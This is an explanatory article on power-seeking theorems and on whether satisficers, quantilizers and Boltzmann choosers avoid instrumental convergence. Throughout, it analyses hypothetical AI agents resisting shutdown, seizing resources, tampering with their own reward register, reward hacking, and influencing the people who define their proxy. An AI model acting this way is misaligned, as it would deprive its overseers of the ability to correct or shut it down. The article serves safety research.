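# Satisficers, quantilizers and Boltzmann-rational agents: do decision rules that do not maximise avoid seeking power?

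## Background: choice rules, goals and power

A choice rule is a procedure for choosing among options, given a goal. In economics and in much of the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), the standard rule is to maximise, which means rating every option by how well it serves the goal and taking the highest-rated one. Many writers on AI safety have argued that a capable machine following this rule would tend to gather power for almost any goal, because power is useful for nearly everything. One natural response is to build machines that follow a milder rule, such as settling for an option that is good enough or choosing at random among the better options. Whether such machines would have less reason to seek power depends on the rule and on what "power" means.

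### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. The errand can end with hot coffee, cold coffee or no coffee. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the agent's goal, say 10 for hot, 6 for cold and 0 for none.

The robot usually can't pick an outcome directly. It picks a plan, and the plan gives each outcome some probability. Decision theorists call this distribution a lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If outcome *i* has probability *xᵢ* and utility *uᵢ*, this is the sum of the products *xᵢuᵢ*. A trip to the canteen that yields hot coffee with probability 0.4, cold coffee with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.

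Four kinds of agent can face the same plans and the same utilities and still behave differently:

- A maximiser picks an option with the highest expected utility.
- A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold, and picks uniformly at random among the acceptable ones.
- A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction *q* of a base distribution, which is a set of probabilities for drawing the options before anyone ranks them.
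- A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility divided by a number *T*, the temperature.

The table shows how likely each agent is to choose each plan. The satisficer's threshold is 6, the quantilizer draws from the best half of a base distribution in which the four plans are equally likely, and the Boltzmann chooser has a temperature of 1.

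| Plan | Hot / cold / none | Expected utility | Maximiser | Satisficer | Quantilizer | Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.8 / 0 / 0.2 | 8 | 100% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Canteen | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 33% | 50% | 24% |
| Vending machine | 0 / 1 / 0 | 6 | 0 | 33% | 0 | 9% |
| Stay put | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

A standard argument for modelling a rational agent as a maximiser is that other agents can be led into pointless losses. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated it with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel without ending up any better off by their own preferences. More generally, the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, implies that an agent safe from such losses behaves as if it maximised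 expected utility for some utility function. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, which would push it towards maximising. If he were right, a rule that does not maximise might not last long in a machine that could rewrite itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes a maximiser in his proofs but doubts that optimisation pressure must produce one.

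### Goals that serve other goals

The coffee robot's utility function covers only coffee, so the robot places no value on its own survival. But it can't deliver coffee if someone switches it off halfway to the café. An article in Scientific American uses the same errand to argue that a machine's tendency to preserve itself follows from having any purpose at all. Survival here is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues as a means to getting coffee. Coffee is its final goal, which it values for its own sake.

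Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early and influential version of this argument. Unless its designers took great care, he argued, a chess robot would resist shutdown, because it could not play chess while switched off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as those that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for design to make a difference.

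The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. According to Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, some instrumental goals are convergent: attaining them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
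- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- acquiring resources

He found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. People file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also allowed for exceptions, since expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or whose rivals have already taken them.

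Bostrom's list does not include keeping options open, but later writers often add it. An agent that doesn't yet know which opportunities will turn up, or that needs several steps to reach its goal, does better if it avoids dead ends. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts this idea at the centre of its mathematical treatment of power-seeking.

Giving a machine a small goal may do little to stop it seeking power if it still maximises expected utility. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that it has succeeded by inspecting them again and again, and every inspection uses resources. The gains shrink quickly, but the agent keeps inspecting, and keeps acquiring what it needs for further tests, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility. An apparent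 remedy is to change the decision rule so that a very high chance of 32 paperclips is enough.

### What "power" means

Tarsney notes that Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers make little explicit use of the concept of power. Later authors used the word to cover survival, resources, information and so on. It has at least three senses in this literature, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

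In everyday speech, power means control over resources or people. The fear that machines might take control away from humanity is about power in this sense.

Power can also mean the number of different outcomes an agent can bring about. In Tarsney's informal version, which allows for uncertainty, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. This notion doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so an observer could in principle compare the agent's power in two situations without knowing its goals.

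Turner, Smith and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average value an agent could obtain across many goals. Money increases power because it helps with most projects, and physical restraint reduces it because it hinders most of them. As a rough illustration, if the utility of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can take the better of two gets 2/3.

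Having more outcomes to choose from never lowers the best value available, so range and average value often rise together. But the average also depends on which goals it includes and how much weight each one gets. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the weight falls on the goal of staying in a particular dead end, that dead end has maximal power.

An agent can become able to bring about more outcomes without gaining control over people, as when someone walks from an ice-cream shop with two flavours to one with thirty. A theorem about numbers of outcomes therefore needs an extra premise to support a conclusion about machines dominating humans. One candidate is that money, energy and computing power widen the range of lotteries open to an agent whatever it is trying to do. Tarsney defends something like this, but grants that treating any resource as useful for every possible end takes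 quite a bit of idealisation.

### Two worries about maximisers

Critics of maximising often have two different dangers in mind, and Omohundro's chess robot can illustrate both. The first is that a strong optimiser can exploit an error in its stated goal. Suppose the robot stores its number of wins in a memory register, and its designers define its utility as the number in that register. The robot's best plan is then to write a bigger number into the register and ignore the chessboard. Omohundro's remedy was to define utility in terms of what should actually happen in the world, in this case winning real games. Even if this completely fixes the first problem, the robot still has a reason to resist shutdown, which is the second danger.

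The first problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary economics, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later reformulation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure, and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

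Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get some tall people who play badly, because height and skill correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form to correct, since ordinary statistical reasoning can allow for it. A more serious form, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old correlation no longer holds, and moderate optimisation may give no warning of this.

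The damage done by hard optimisation depends on the errors in the proxy, the measurable stand-in for the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses what happens as one selects for ever higher proxy scores. If extremely good true results are common relative to extremely large errors, selection keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, the benefit fades, and in the worst cases further selection makes the true result worse.

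Something similar happens when developers train language models against a reward model, a learned predictor of human judgement. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), higher reward usually goes with better answers early in training, but strong optimisation then tends to produce unusual outputs that the reward model's training data barely covered, and for these outputs the reward stops tracking quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a decline in quality in 2023. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that their experiment was a simulation of the problem, because the "true" score came from a second, fixed model standing in for human judges.

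Goodhart's law is a clear reason to use milder rules. If the worst errors are at the very top of the ranking, an agent that doesn't insist on the top option will run into them less often. Jessica Taylor developed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly for this reason. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that trades stocks to make money without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

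MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer would also be less likely to seize resources, provided that such behaviour is very unlikely under its base distribution. The protection would then come mostly from the base distribution, and an agent could decline to maximise without having one that disfavours taking resources.

Both dangers can also occur in the same system. *The Veto Variable* suggests that a capable optimiser's easiest way to get a high proxy score may be to influence the people who define and enforce the proxy. The paper presents this as its own inference, which goes beyond Gao, Schulman and Hilton's result. But the case for moderation is weaker when the concern is power-seeking, because errors in a stated goal may do the most harm only at extreme scores, whereas survival is useful at every level of ambition. For example, a robot that would accept cold coffee still has to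 keep running until it reaches the vending machine.

### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study the second worry with a simplified scene from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. These are the only outcomes, and the agent can bring about any of them with certainty, so each available lottery puts probability 1 on a single outcome.

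A utility function can assign any numbers to the three outcomes, regardless of the game's usual score. The paper's standard illustration uses 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. In some orders death gets the 10, so a maximiser heads straight for the ghost. That would be an odd goal to give a machine, but it has to be counted along with the others because the argument is about goals in general.

Going right counts as seeking power in the sense of range, because it keeps two outcomes within reach while going left leaves one. It also has the higher average value, 2/3 compared with 1/2 in the earlier calculation. It involves no control over anyone. The example is useful because survival has no value in itself here, so an agent that avoids the ghost does so only for the outcomes it can then reach.

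Turner, Smith and colleagues showed that maximisers avoid immediate death in Pac-Man under most goals. Turner and Tadepalli later argued that this tendency extends to satisficers, to Boltzmann choosers and to quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform. A satisficer may be indifferent between the outcomes it finds acceptable, but staying alive can lead to two outcomes that might pass its threshold (the two fruits), while dying leads to only one (the ghost).

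## Why most goals favour the larger set of options

Turning the Pac-Man example into a theorem requires exact definitions of "power" and "most goals", and the options on the right must also resemble the option on the left in a particular way. Turner and colleagues did this for maximisers in a 2021 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Turner and Tadepalli then extended the counting to other decision rules, including some that are clearly irrational.

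### Power in a Markov decision process

The 2021 paper uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The environment is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, much as the coffee robot's utility function did for every outcome. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

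Since rewards arrive over time, the model has to weigh early ones against late ones. It multiplies a reward *t* steps away by *γᵗ*, where the discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1. An agent with *γ* near 0 cares about little beyond the next state, while for an agent with *γ* near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be the discounted total that an optimal policy earns from state *s* under reward function *R*. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

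Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change it. The factor in front rescales the total, which would otherwise tend to grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

When each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the formula gives the earlier values of 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 where the agent can settle in the better of two states. If the agent can stay in the first state but can visit the second at most every other step, its power falls between these values, at (2/3 + *γ*/2)/(1 + *γ*), or about 0.61 when *γ* is 0.5. The agent can still reach both states, but it cannot stay in the second when that one has the higher reward. The measure therefore depends on how well an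 agent can use its options as well as how many it has.

An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Power-seeking in this sense is always relative to another action, and even avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man can qualify.

### Reward functions and open options

Whether optimal policies tend to seek power seems to depend on what one believes about the reward function. Someone who is certain that an agent gets a reward of 1 for dying and 0 for everything else should expect it to die. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by grouping each reward function with every function that assigns the same rewards to states in a different order. This group is the reward function's orbit. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the other.

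One of Turner and colleagues' results holds at every discount rate. Suppose that relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. Under some further conditions on how the two sides connect, going right then tends to be optimal and to lead to more power. They suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room would therefore tend not to break a vase straight away, since breaking it strictly reduces the robot's options. But few environments have such an exact symmetry, because the two sides must match step by step.

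A more widely applicable theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future, which corresponds to *γ* = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the theorem compares only terminal states, which the agent can never leave, and loops that it repeats for ever. The agent tends not to end up in any particular one of these when at least two others are available. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the full Pac-Man game, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings open.

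The theorem also applies to staying permanently in a harmless state. A robot that tends to avoid being off for ever also tends to avoid staying permanently in the exact centre of the living room, although it may well pass through.

Whether most goals favour the larger set of options depends on how patient the agent is. With *γ* = 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next state. If all states have the same reward distribution, the next state on the left is as likely to be better as the one on the right, however many options lie beyond them.

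Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample that optimal policies do not always tend to seek power. In a small environment with uniformly random rewards, going north gives the agent a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three random numbers, and going north-east gives it 2/3, the average for the best of two. Yet north is optimal only a third of the time, and north-east two-thirds. Going north also lets the agent reach everything it could reach by going north-east, so under most reward functions north is a detour. This problem does not arise at a fork where the two actions lead to separate sets of resting places. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, as with death in Pac-Man.

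All of these results assume a finite, fully observable environment and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The last assumption is strong, since learned policies are rarely optimal, and it would also exclude satisficers, quantilizers and Boltzmann choosers.

### Six goals for Pac-Man

The simplified Pac-Man scene leaves out time. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 have six possible orders, which make up one orbit. The table also includes a minimiser, an agent that picks an option with the lowest expected utility.

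| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

The maximiser survives under four of the six goals. The same is true for any three distinct numbers, because each outcome gets the highest number in two of the six orders.

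The minimiser also survives under four goals, though not the same four. Both agents survive only when the ghost is worth 5. Minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative, so the maximiser's guarantee carries over. But an agent that systematically gets what it rates worst is about as far from rational choice as an agent can be. Turner and Tadepalli treat the minimiser's equal survival rate as a clue that the tendency has little to do with choosing well.

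We can find the four survival rows by swapping numbers in the two fatal ones, without working out all six. The maximiser dies in the row 10, 5, 0. Swapping the numbers of the ghost and the cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and the agent picks the cherry. Swapping the numbers of the ghost and the apple gives 0, 5, 10, and the agent picks the apple. The same swaps turn the other fatal row, 10, 0, 5, into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. Each fatal goal thus has two partners that lead to survival, and no two fatal goals share a partner.

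### Retargeting and the counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli generalise this pairing to any two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*, and to any adjustable parameter that influences a decision. The parameter is usually a utility function, but they also mention an agent with a setting from 1 to 6, which runs into the ghost on setting 1 and escapes on the other five. In the Pac-Man scene, *A* contains the ghost and *B* contains the two fruits. A "death goal" here means a utility function that makes the agent more likely to pick from *A* than from *B*, and a "survival goal" means one that makes it more likely to pick from *B*.

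The orbit of a utility function contains every distinct rearrangement of its values. The orbit of 10, 5, 0 has six members. The orbit of 10, 0, 0 has three, because only the position of the 10 matters. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, its orbit contains only that function.

*B* then has the advantage over *A* "for most" goals, with strength *n*, if every orbit satisfies

number of survival goals ≥ *n* × number of death goals

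The inequality has to hold in the orbit of every utility function the agent might have. For the Pac-Man maximiser, *n* is 2, and the orbit of 10, 5, 0 just meets the inequality because it has four survival goals, exactly twice its two death goals.

Goals under which the agent is equally likely to pick from either set count on neither side, which can make "most" a little misleading. Take the utilities 10, 10 and 0 and a maximiser that breaks ties at random. If both fruits are worth 10, the agent survives. If the ghost and one fruit are worth 10, it has an even chance of dying. The orbit contains one survival goal, no death goals and two ties, so it satisfies the relation although only a third of its members strictly favour survival. The relation does guarantee that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of every orbit gives *B* at least as good a chance as *A*.

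The relation also compares only two sets at a time. If *B* beats *A* for most goals and a third set, *C*, beats *B* for most goals, the two majorities may consist of different goals. It is even possible for *A* to beat *C* for most goals, a kind of cycle that sometimes occurs in elections.

A decision procedure is simply retargetable from *A* to *B* if a single permutation turns every death goal into a survival goal. This is enough for a strength of 1. A permutation never maps two different goals to the same goal, so there are at least as many survival goals as death goals.

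To get a higher strength, Turner and Tadepalli require *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every death goal in the orbit into a survival goal.
- The new goals are among those the agent could have.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new goal, even if they start from different death goals.

Theorem 3.6 states that a procedure which meets these conditions favours *B* for most goals with strength *n*. To prove this, suppose an orbit contains *d* death goals. Applying one of the permutations to all of them gives *d* different survival goals. Applying another gives *d* more, all of them new by the last condition. Together, the *n* permutations give *n* × *d* different survival goals, which all belong to the orbit because they are rearrangements of goals in it. The orbit therefore contains at least *n* times as many survival goals as death goals.

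The last condition is easy to overlook, and Turner and Tadepalli construct an example in which it fails. With utilities listed in the order ghost, cherry, apple, the agent dies under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survives under the other three arrangements. Swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's value always turns a death goal into a survival goal, so two permutations work. The orbit is still evenly split, rather than having twice as many survival goals, because both swaps map the three death goals to the same three survival goals.

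### Copies of the smaller set

Checking these conditions directly is laborious, so a test that applies to the options themselves is useful. Permuting the outcomes turns one lottery into another. For example, swapping ghost and cherry turns "the ghost for certain" into "the cherry for certain".

*B* contains *n* copies of *A* if there are *n* permutations that each turn *A* into a part of *B* and leave the other copies in place. Applying any of these permutations twice must also return the agent's options to where they started, as a swap does. The two fruits contain two copies of the ghost because the ghost can be swapped with either the cherry or the apple, and each swap leaves the other fruit in place.

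The permutations must also leave the full set of available lotteries unchanged, because an agent's chance of picking an option can depend on the other options. Suppose Pac-Man had a fourth option that led to the ghost or the cherry with equal probability. Swapping ghost and apple would turn this into an even chance of apple or cherry, which isn't available, so the theorem would no longer apply with those swaps.

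When every outcome is available for certain, the comparison depends only on how many outcomes each option leads to. If going right leads to 500 times as many outcomes as going left, *B* contains 500 copies of *A*, and under at least 500 of every 501 goals in an orbit, the agent is at least as likely to choose from *B* as from *A*. Turner and colleagues had conjectured a bound of this kind for optimal policies, and Turner and Tadepalli proved it.

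The guarantee counts only whole copies of *A*, which can leave some outcomes in *B* uncounted. With 2 ways to die and 51 ways to live, *B* contains 25 copies of *A* with one outcome left over, so the guarantee is 25/26, or about 96.15%. Turner (2021), in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, conjectured that the true bound is the plain fraction, here 51/53, or about 96.23%. When outcomes are certain and no two utilities are equal, a direct count confirms this for a maximiser, because the highest utility falls on each of the 53 outcomes equally often. In 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", on the grounds that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. Turner's work with Tadepalli removes the assumption of optimality, but how the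 results apply to trained agents is a separate problem.

Counting every member of an orbit once is also an assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* discusses how such theorems bear on actual risk.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

So far, the counting argument has applied only to procedures shown to be retargetable. Theorem A.13 covers the whole class of utility-only rules, whose choice probabilities depend only on the list of expected utilities of the available options (and so may depend on the number of options). If *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, and the permutations leave the complete set of options unchanged, every utility-only rule favours *B* for most goals, with strength *n*.

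The proof relies on relabelling the goal and the options together. For example, a lottery with a 30% chance of the ghost, worth 10, and a 70% chance of the cherry, worth 5, has an expected utility of 6.5. If we swap ghost and cherry in both the lottery and the utility function, the lottery has a 30% chance of the cherry, now worth 10, and a 70% chance of the ghost, now worth 5. Its expected utility is still 6.5. A utility-only agent cannot distinguish the two situations, so it must pick the cherry under the new goal exactly as often as it picked the ghost under the old one.

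Suppose such an agent in the Pac-Man scene has a death goal, so that it picks the ghost more often than the two fruits together. Swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their chances of being picked, and leaves the apple's chance the same. The cherry is then more likely than the ghost and the apple together, so the new goal is a survival goal. Swapping the values of the ghost and the apple instead gives another survival goal, under which the apple is more likely than the other two together. These two survival goals must be different, because the cherry and the apple can't each be more likely than the other two outcomes combined. All the conditions of the counting theorem hold, so the agent has at least twice as many survival goals as death goals.

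Turner and Tadepalli use this reasoning to prove the same result for seven particular ways of choosing:

- Maximising, where a set counts as chosen if it contains an option with the highest expected utility.
- Picking uniformly at random among the options that tie for the highest expected utility.
- Minimising expected utility.
- Boltzmann choice.
- Drawing *k* options uniformly at random and taking the best of them.
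- Satisficing.
- Quantilizing with a uniform base distribution.

For every rule on the list except quantilizing, they also prove a version of the result for probability distributions over utility functions, so it still holds when designers are unsure which goal their agent will end up with.

Many other rules are also utility-only. One is to pick the option whose expected utility is closest to 5. With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, an agent following this rule picks the option worth 5, which is the ghost in two of the six orders and a fruit in the other four. Another is to toss a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise expected utility. The theorem applies however hard an agent optimises, and in whichever direction, as long as its choice depends only on expected utility.

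The theorem's conclusion can fail for an agent that does the same thing whatever its goal. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that always goes to the ghost, and so dies, whatever utility it assigns to that outcome. Swapping utilities never redirects it. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about how the agent chooses as well as facts about the options. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* similarly argues that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires a view on how an AI will select plans.

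### Every utility-only rule has the same average

The relabelling argument also bears on whether milder rules are safer. Suppose the agent can have any of *m* outcomes for certain, *k* of these require it to survive, and a utility-only rule always makes it pick exactly one. Its chance of survival, averaged over the whole orbit, is then *k*/*m*. In the Pac-Man scene, this is 2/3 for every such rule.

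To see why, list all the ways of assigning the utilities to the outcomes and compare the ghost with the cherry. For each assignment there is a partner in which these two have exchanged values, and the agent picks the cherry under the partner as often as it picks the ghost under the original. Over the whole list, then, the two outcomes come up equally often. The same is true of any other pair, so all *m* outcomes have the same average chance. Under each assignment the chances add up to 1, so the average chance of each outcome is 1/*m*, and the *k* outcomes that require survival have *k*/*m* between them. (If some utilities are equal, each member of the orbit appears in the list the same number of times, so the average doesn't change.)

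The rules differ only in how the chance of survival varies from goal to goal. In the Pac-Man scene, a maximiser survives with certainty under four of the six goals and never under the other two. A minimiser also survives under four goals, but not the same four. An agent that picks an outcome uniformly at random survives with probability 2/3 under every goal. Boltzmann choosers and uniform quantilizers must also average 2/3, as must satisficers whenever at least one outcome reaches their threshold. If no outcome reaches it and the satisficer therefore picks nothing, the chances of the outcomes no longer add up to 1 and the argument fails.

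Counting goals can therefore be a misleading way to judge how likely an agent is to survive. All six goals are survival goals for the random agent, against four for the maximiser, yet the random agent is no more likely to survive on average. If we know only that the agent's goal is in the orbit, and every goal in the orbit is equally likely, replacing the maximiser with any other utility-only rule does not change the overall probability of survival. For a particular goal, the choice of rule can matter a great deal. If the ghost is worth 0, the maximiser always survives, whereas the random agent dies a third of the time. If the ghost is worth 10, the maximiser always dies and the random agent usually survives.

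The equal shares also show that these agents have no special attachment to life. On average, they end up with the ghost exactly as often as with the cherry. It is equally correct to say that most goals lead a maximiser to avoid the cherry, since most favour either the ghost or the apple. Survival has the advantage only because two of the outcomes are behind one door of the maze and one is behind the other.

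### Variety without control

Suppose now that Pac-Man can no longer choose his fruit when he goes right. If he survives, a fair coin decides whether he gets the cherry or the apple. The number of possible outcomes is the same as before, but he has only two options, and the value of surviving is the average value of the two fruits.

With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser compares this average with the value of the ghost:

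- If the ghost is worth 10, survival is worth 2.5, and the agent chooses death. This happens in two of the six orders.
- If the ghost is worth 5, survival is also worth 5, and the two options tie in two orders.
- If the ghost is worth 0, survival is worth 7.5, and the agent chooses to live, again in two orders.

The tendency to survive has disappeared. The theorem doesn't apply, because the option on the right is not a copy of the one on the left. Swapping ghost and cherry turns "the ghost for certain" into "the cherry for certain", which Pac-Man can no longer have. Surviving also has no advantage under the formal measure of power. With uniformly random utilities, the coin toss is worth 1/2 on average, the same as the ghost.

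Whether most goals favour death or survival depends on the numbers, and so varies between orbits. With 10, 9 and 0, the agent prefers death whenever the ghost is worth 10 or 9, so four of the six goals favour death. With 10, 1 and 0, four favour survival.

Having more options on the right isn't enough, either. Suppose Pac-Man can choose between two gambles if he survives, one with a 60% chance of the cherry and a 40% chance of the apple, and the other with the odds reversed. He now has two options on the right and one on the left, as in the original scene. But with the utilities 10, 9 and 0, he prefers death under four of the six goals, because when the ghost is worth 9 the best gamble offers only 6. Going right has slightly more power by the formal measure, with an average value of about 0.53 against 0.5. So an option can have more power and still be preferred under only a minority of the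 goals in some orbits.

Real environments will seldom have exact symmetries. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make their theorems' conditions hard to satisfy, and they leave options that are "almost similar" to future work. In the 2021 post on the strength of instrumental convergence, Turner sketched an argument that the theorems should nearly hold in environments with nearly the right symmetries, at least when rewards are uniformly random. This seems to be right for the gambles in the Pac-Man scene. If Pac-Man had a 95% chance of getting the fruit of his choice, he would prefer that gamble to a ghost worth 9, because the gamble would be worth at least 9.5. With a lowest utility of 0, the usual majority for survival would then fail only in orbits where the middle value was at least 95% of the highest.

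## Satisficing: accepting any option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" for the way people and animals choose when they can't work out which option is best. Turner and Tadepalli take the rule from a 1956 paper in which he argued that living things generally make satisfactory choices that fall well short of the best ones. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, published a year earlier, described how such a choice might work. It criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the possible results of every option, ranks them consistently and can compute the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in situations of any complexity.

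Simon was concerned with how much thinking a decision takes. Writers on AI safety became interested in satisficing because an agent that accepts any good enough option might have no reason to pursue its goal to extremes. That purpose requires more of the rule than Simon's did. A chess player who stops at a good move saves time whichever good move it is, but if some of a machine's acceptable plans involve seizing resources, safety depends on which plan the machine picks.

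### Simon's house-seller

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon gives every satisfactory price a pay-off of 1 and every unsatisfactory price a pay-off of 0, so $16,000 and $25,000 count the same. Any sensible seller would rather have $25,000, but Simon argues that the seller may never face that choice. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so he takes the first satisfactory one.

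Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) presented this as a trade-off between simplifying the problem until the best answer is computable and keeping more of the real world in the model but accepting an answer that is good enough.

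An agent that uses a threshold may still be maximising. In an appendix to the earlier paper, Simon calculated the acceptance price that gives the highest expected sale price. It equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offer and choosing well afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must accept the last one. On the day before the last, he should accept anything above $15,000, the average last-day offer. A day earlier he should hold out for $16,250, because waiting gives him an even chance of accepting an offer that averages $17,500 the next day and an even chance of refusing it and getting $15,000 on average on the last day. An observer would see only that he accepts the first offer above a certain figure. To calculate that figure, however, the seller needs to know the odds of every later offer,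 and Simon thought most people would start high and adjust as offers came in.

Later writers have used "satisficer" for at least three rules:

- A sequential satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first acceptable one, like the house-seller.
- A random satisficer picks uniformly among all the acceptable options. This is Turner and Tadepalli's version, and "satisficer" on its own means this one.
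- A capped maximiser treats all outcomes above a certain level as equally good, and then maximises expected utility.

### Taking the first acceptable option

Whether a sequential satisficer seeks power depends on the order in which it considers its options. In the Pac-Man scene, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, two of the three outcomes are always acceptable. If Pac-Man considers the ghost first, he accepts it whenever it is worth 10 or 5, so he dies under four of the six goals. If he considers it second, he dies only when the fruit he considered first is worth 0, which happens under two goals. If he considers it last, he always survives, because at least one fruit is acceptable.

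If the ghost comes first in the queue, most goals lead to death, the reverse of what happens with rules that depend only on expected utility. The theorem does not cover this agent, because its choice also depends on the order of the queue. If the agent shuffles the queue before each choice, it is equally likely to choose any acceptable option, which makes it a random satisficer.

In a machine, the search order would come from the planning method. A planner that tries short, familiar plans first might find the vending machine long before it reached a plan to take over the canteen. Its safety would then depend on the search order, and a different planner with the same threshold could behave quite differently. Simon admitted that no theory predicted the order in which chess players would examine their moves.

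Two of Simon's refinements could also make a sequential satisficer less mild over time. He suggested that the threshold, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A coffee robot that started with a threshold of 6 and found satisfactory options easily might raise its threshold to 8. Only the café would then be good enough, so the robot would choose like a maximiser. An agent that finds nothing acceptable may also search for options it had not considered. Simon called an agent more persistent if it relies more on this search than on lowering its threshold. A persistent agent with a difficult goal could therefore find plans for acquiring resources even if none were among its original options.

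### Capping the utility

Simon's formal rule required an option whose possible outcomes were all satisfactory. A forced checkmate meets this standard, but a robot fetching coffee may have no plan that is certain to work. One way to relax the rule is to accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of a satisfactory outcome, which makes the agent a satisficer in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. Another is to look for the plan most likely to have a satisfactory outcome, which makes the agent a capped maximiser.

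The difference between a capped maximiser and a satisficer matters a great deal for power-seeking. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on agents that don't try too hard, describes an AI with the job of painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so painting more cars adds nothing. Suppose it can paint the car with the equipment at hand, with a 95% chance of success. It could also secure a private power supply, stockpile paint and keep everyone out of the garage, raising the chance to 99.9%. A capped maximiser takes the second plan, because 0.999 is more than 0.95. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts either plan.

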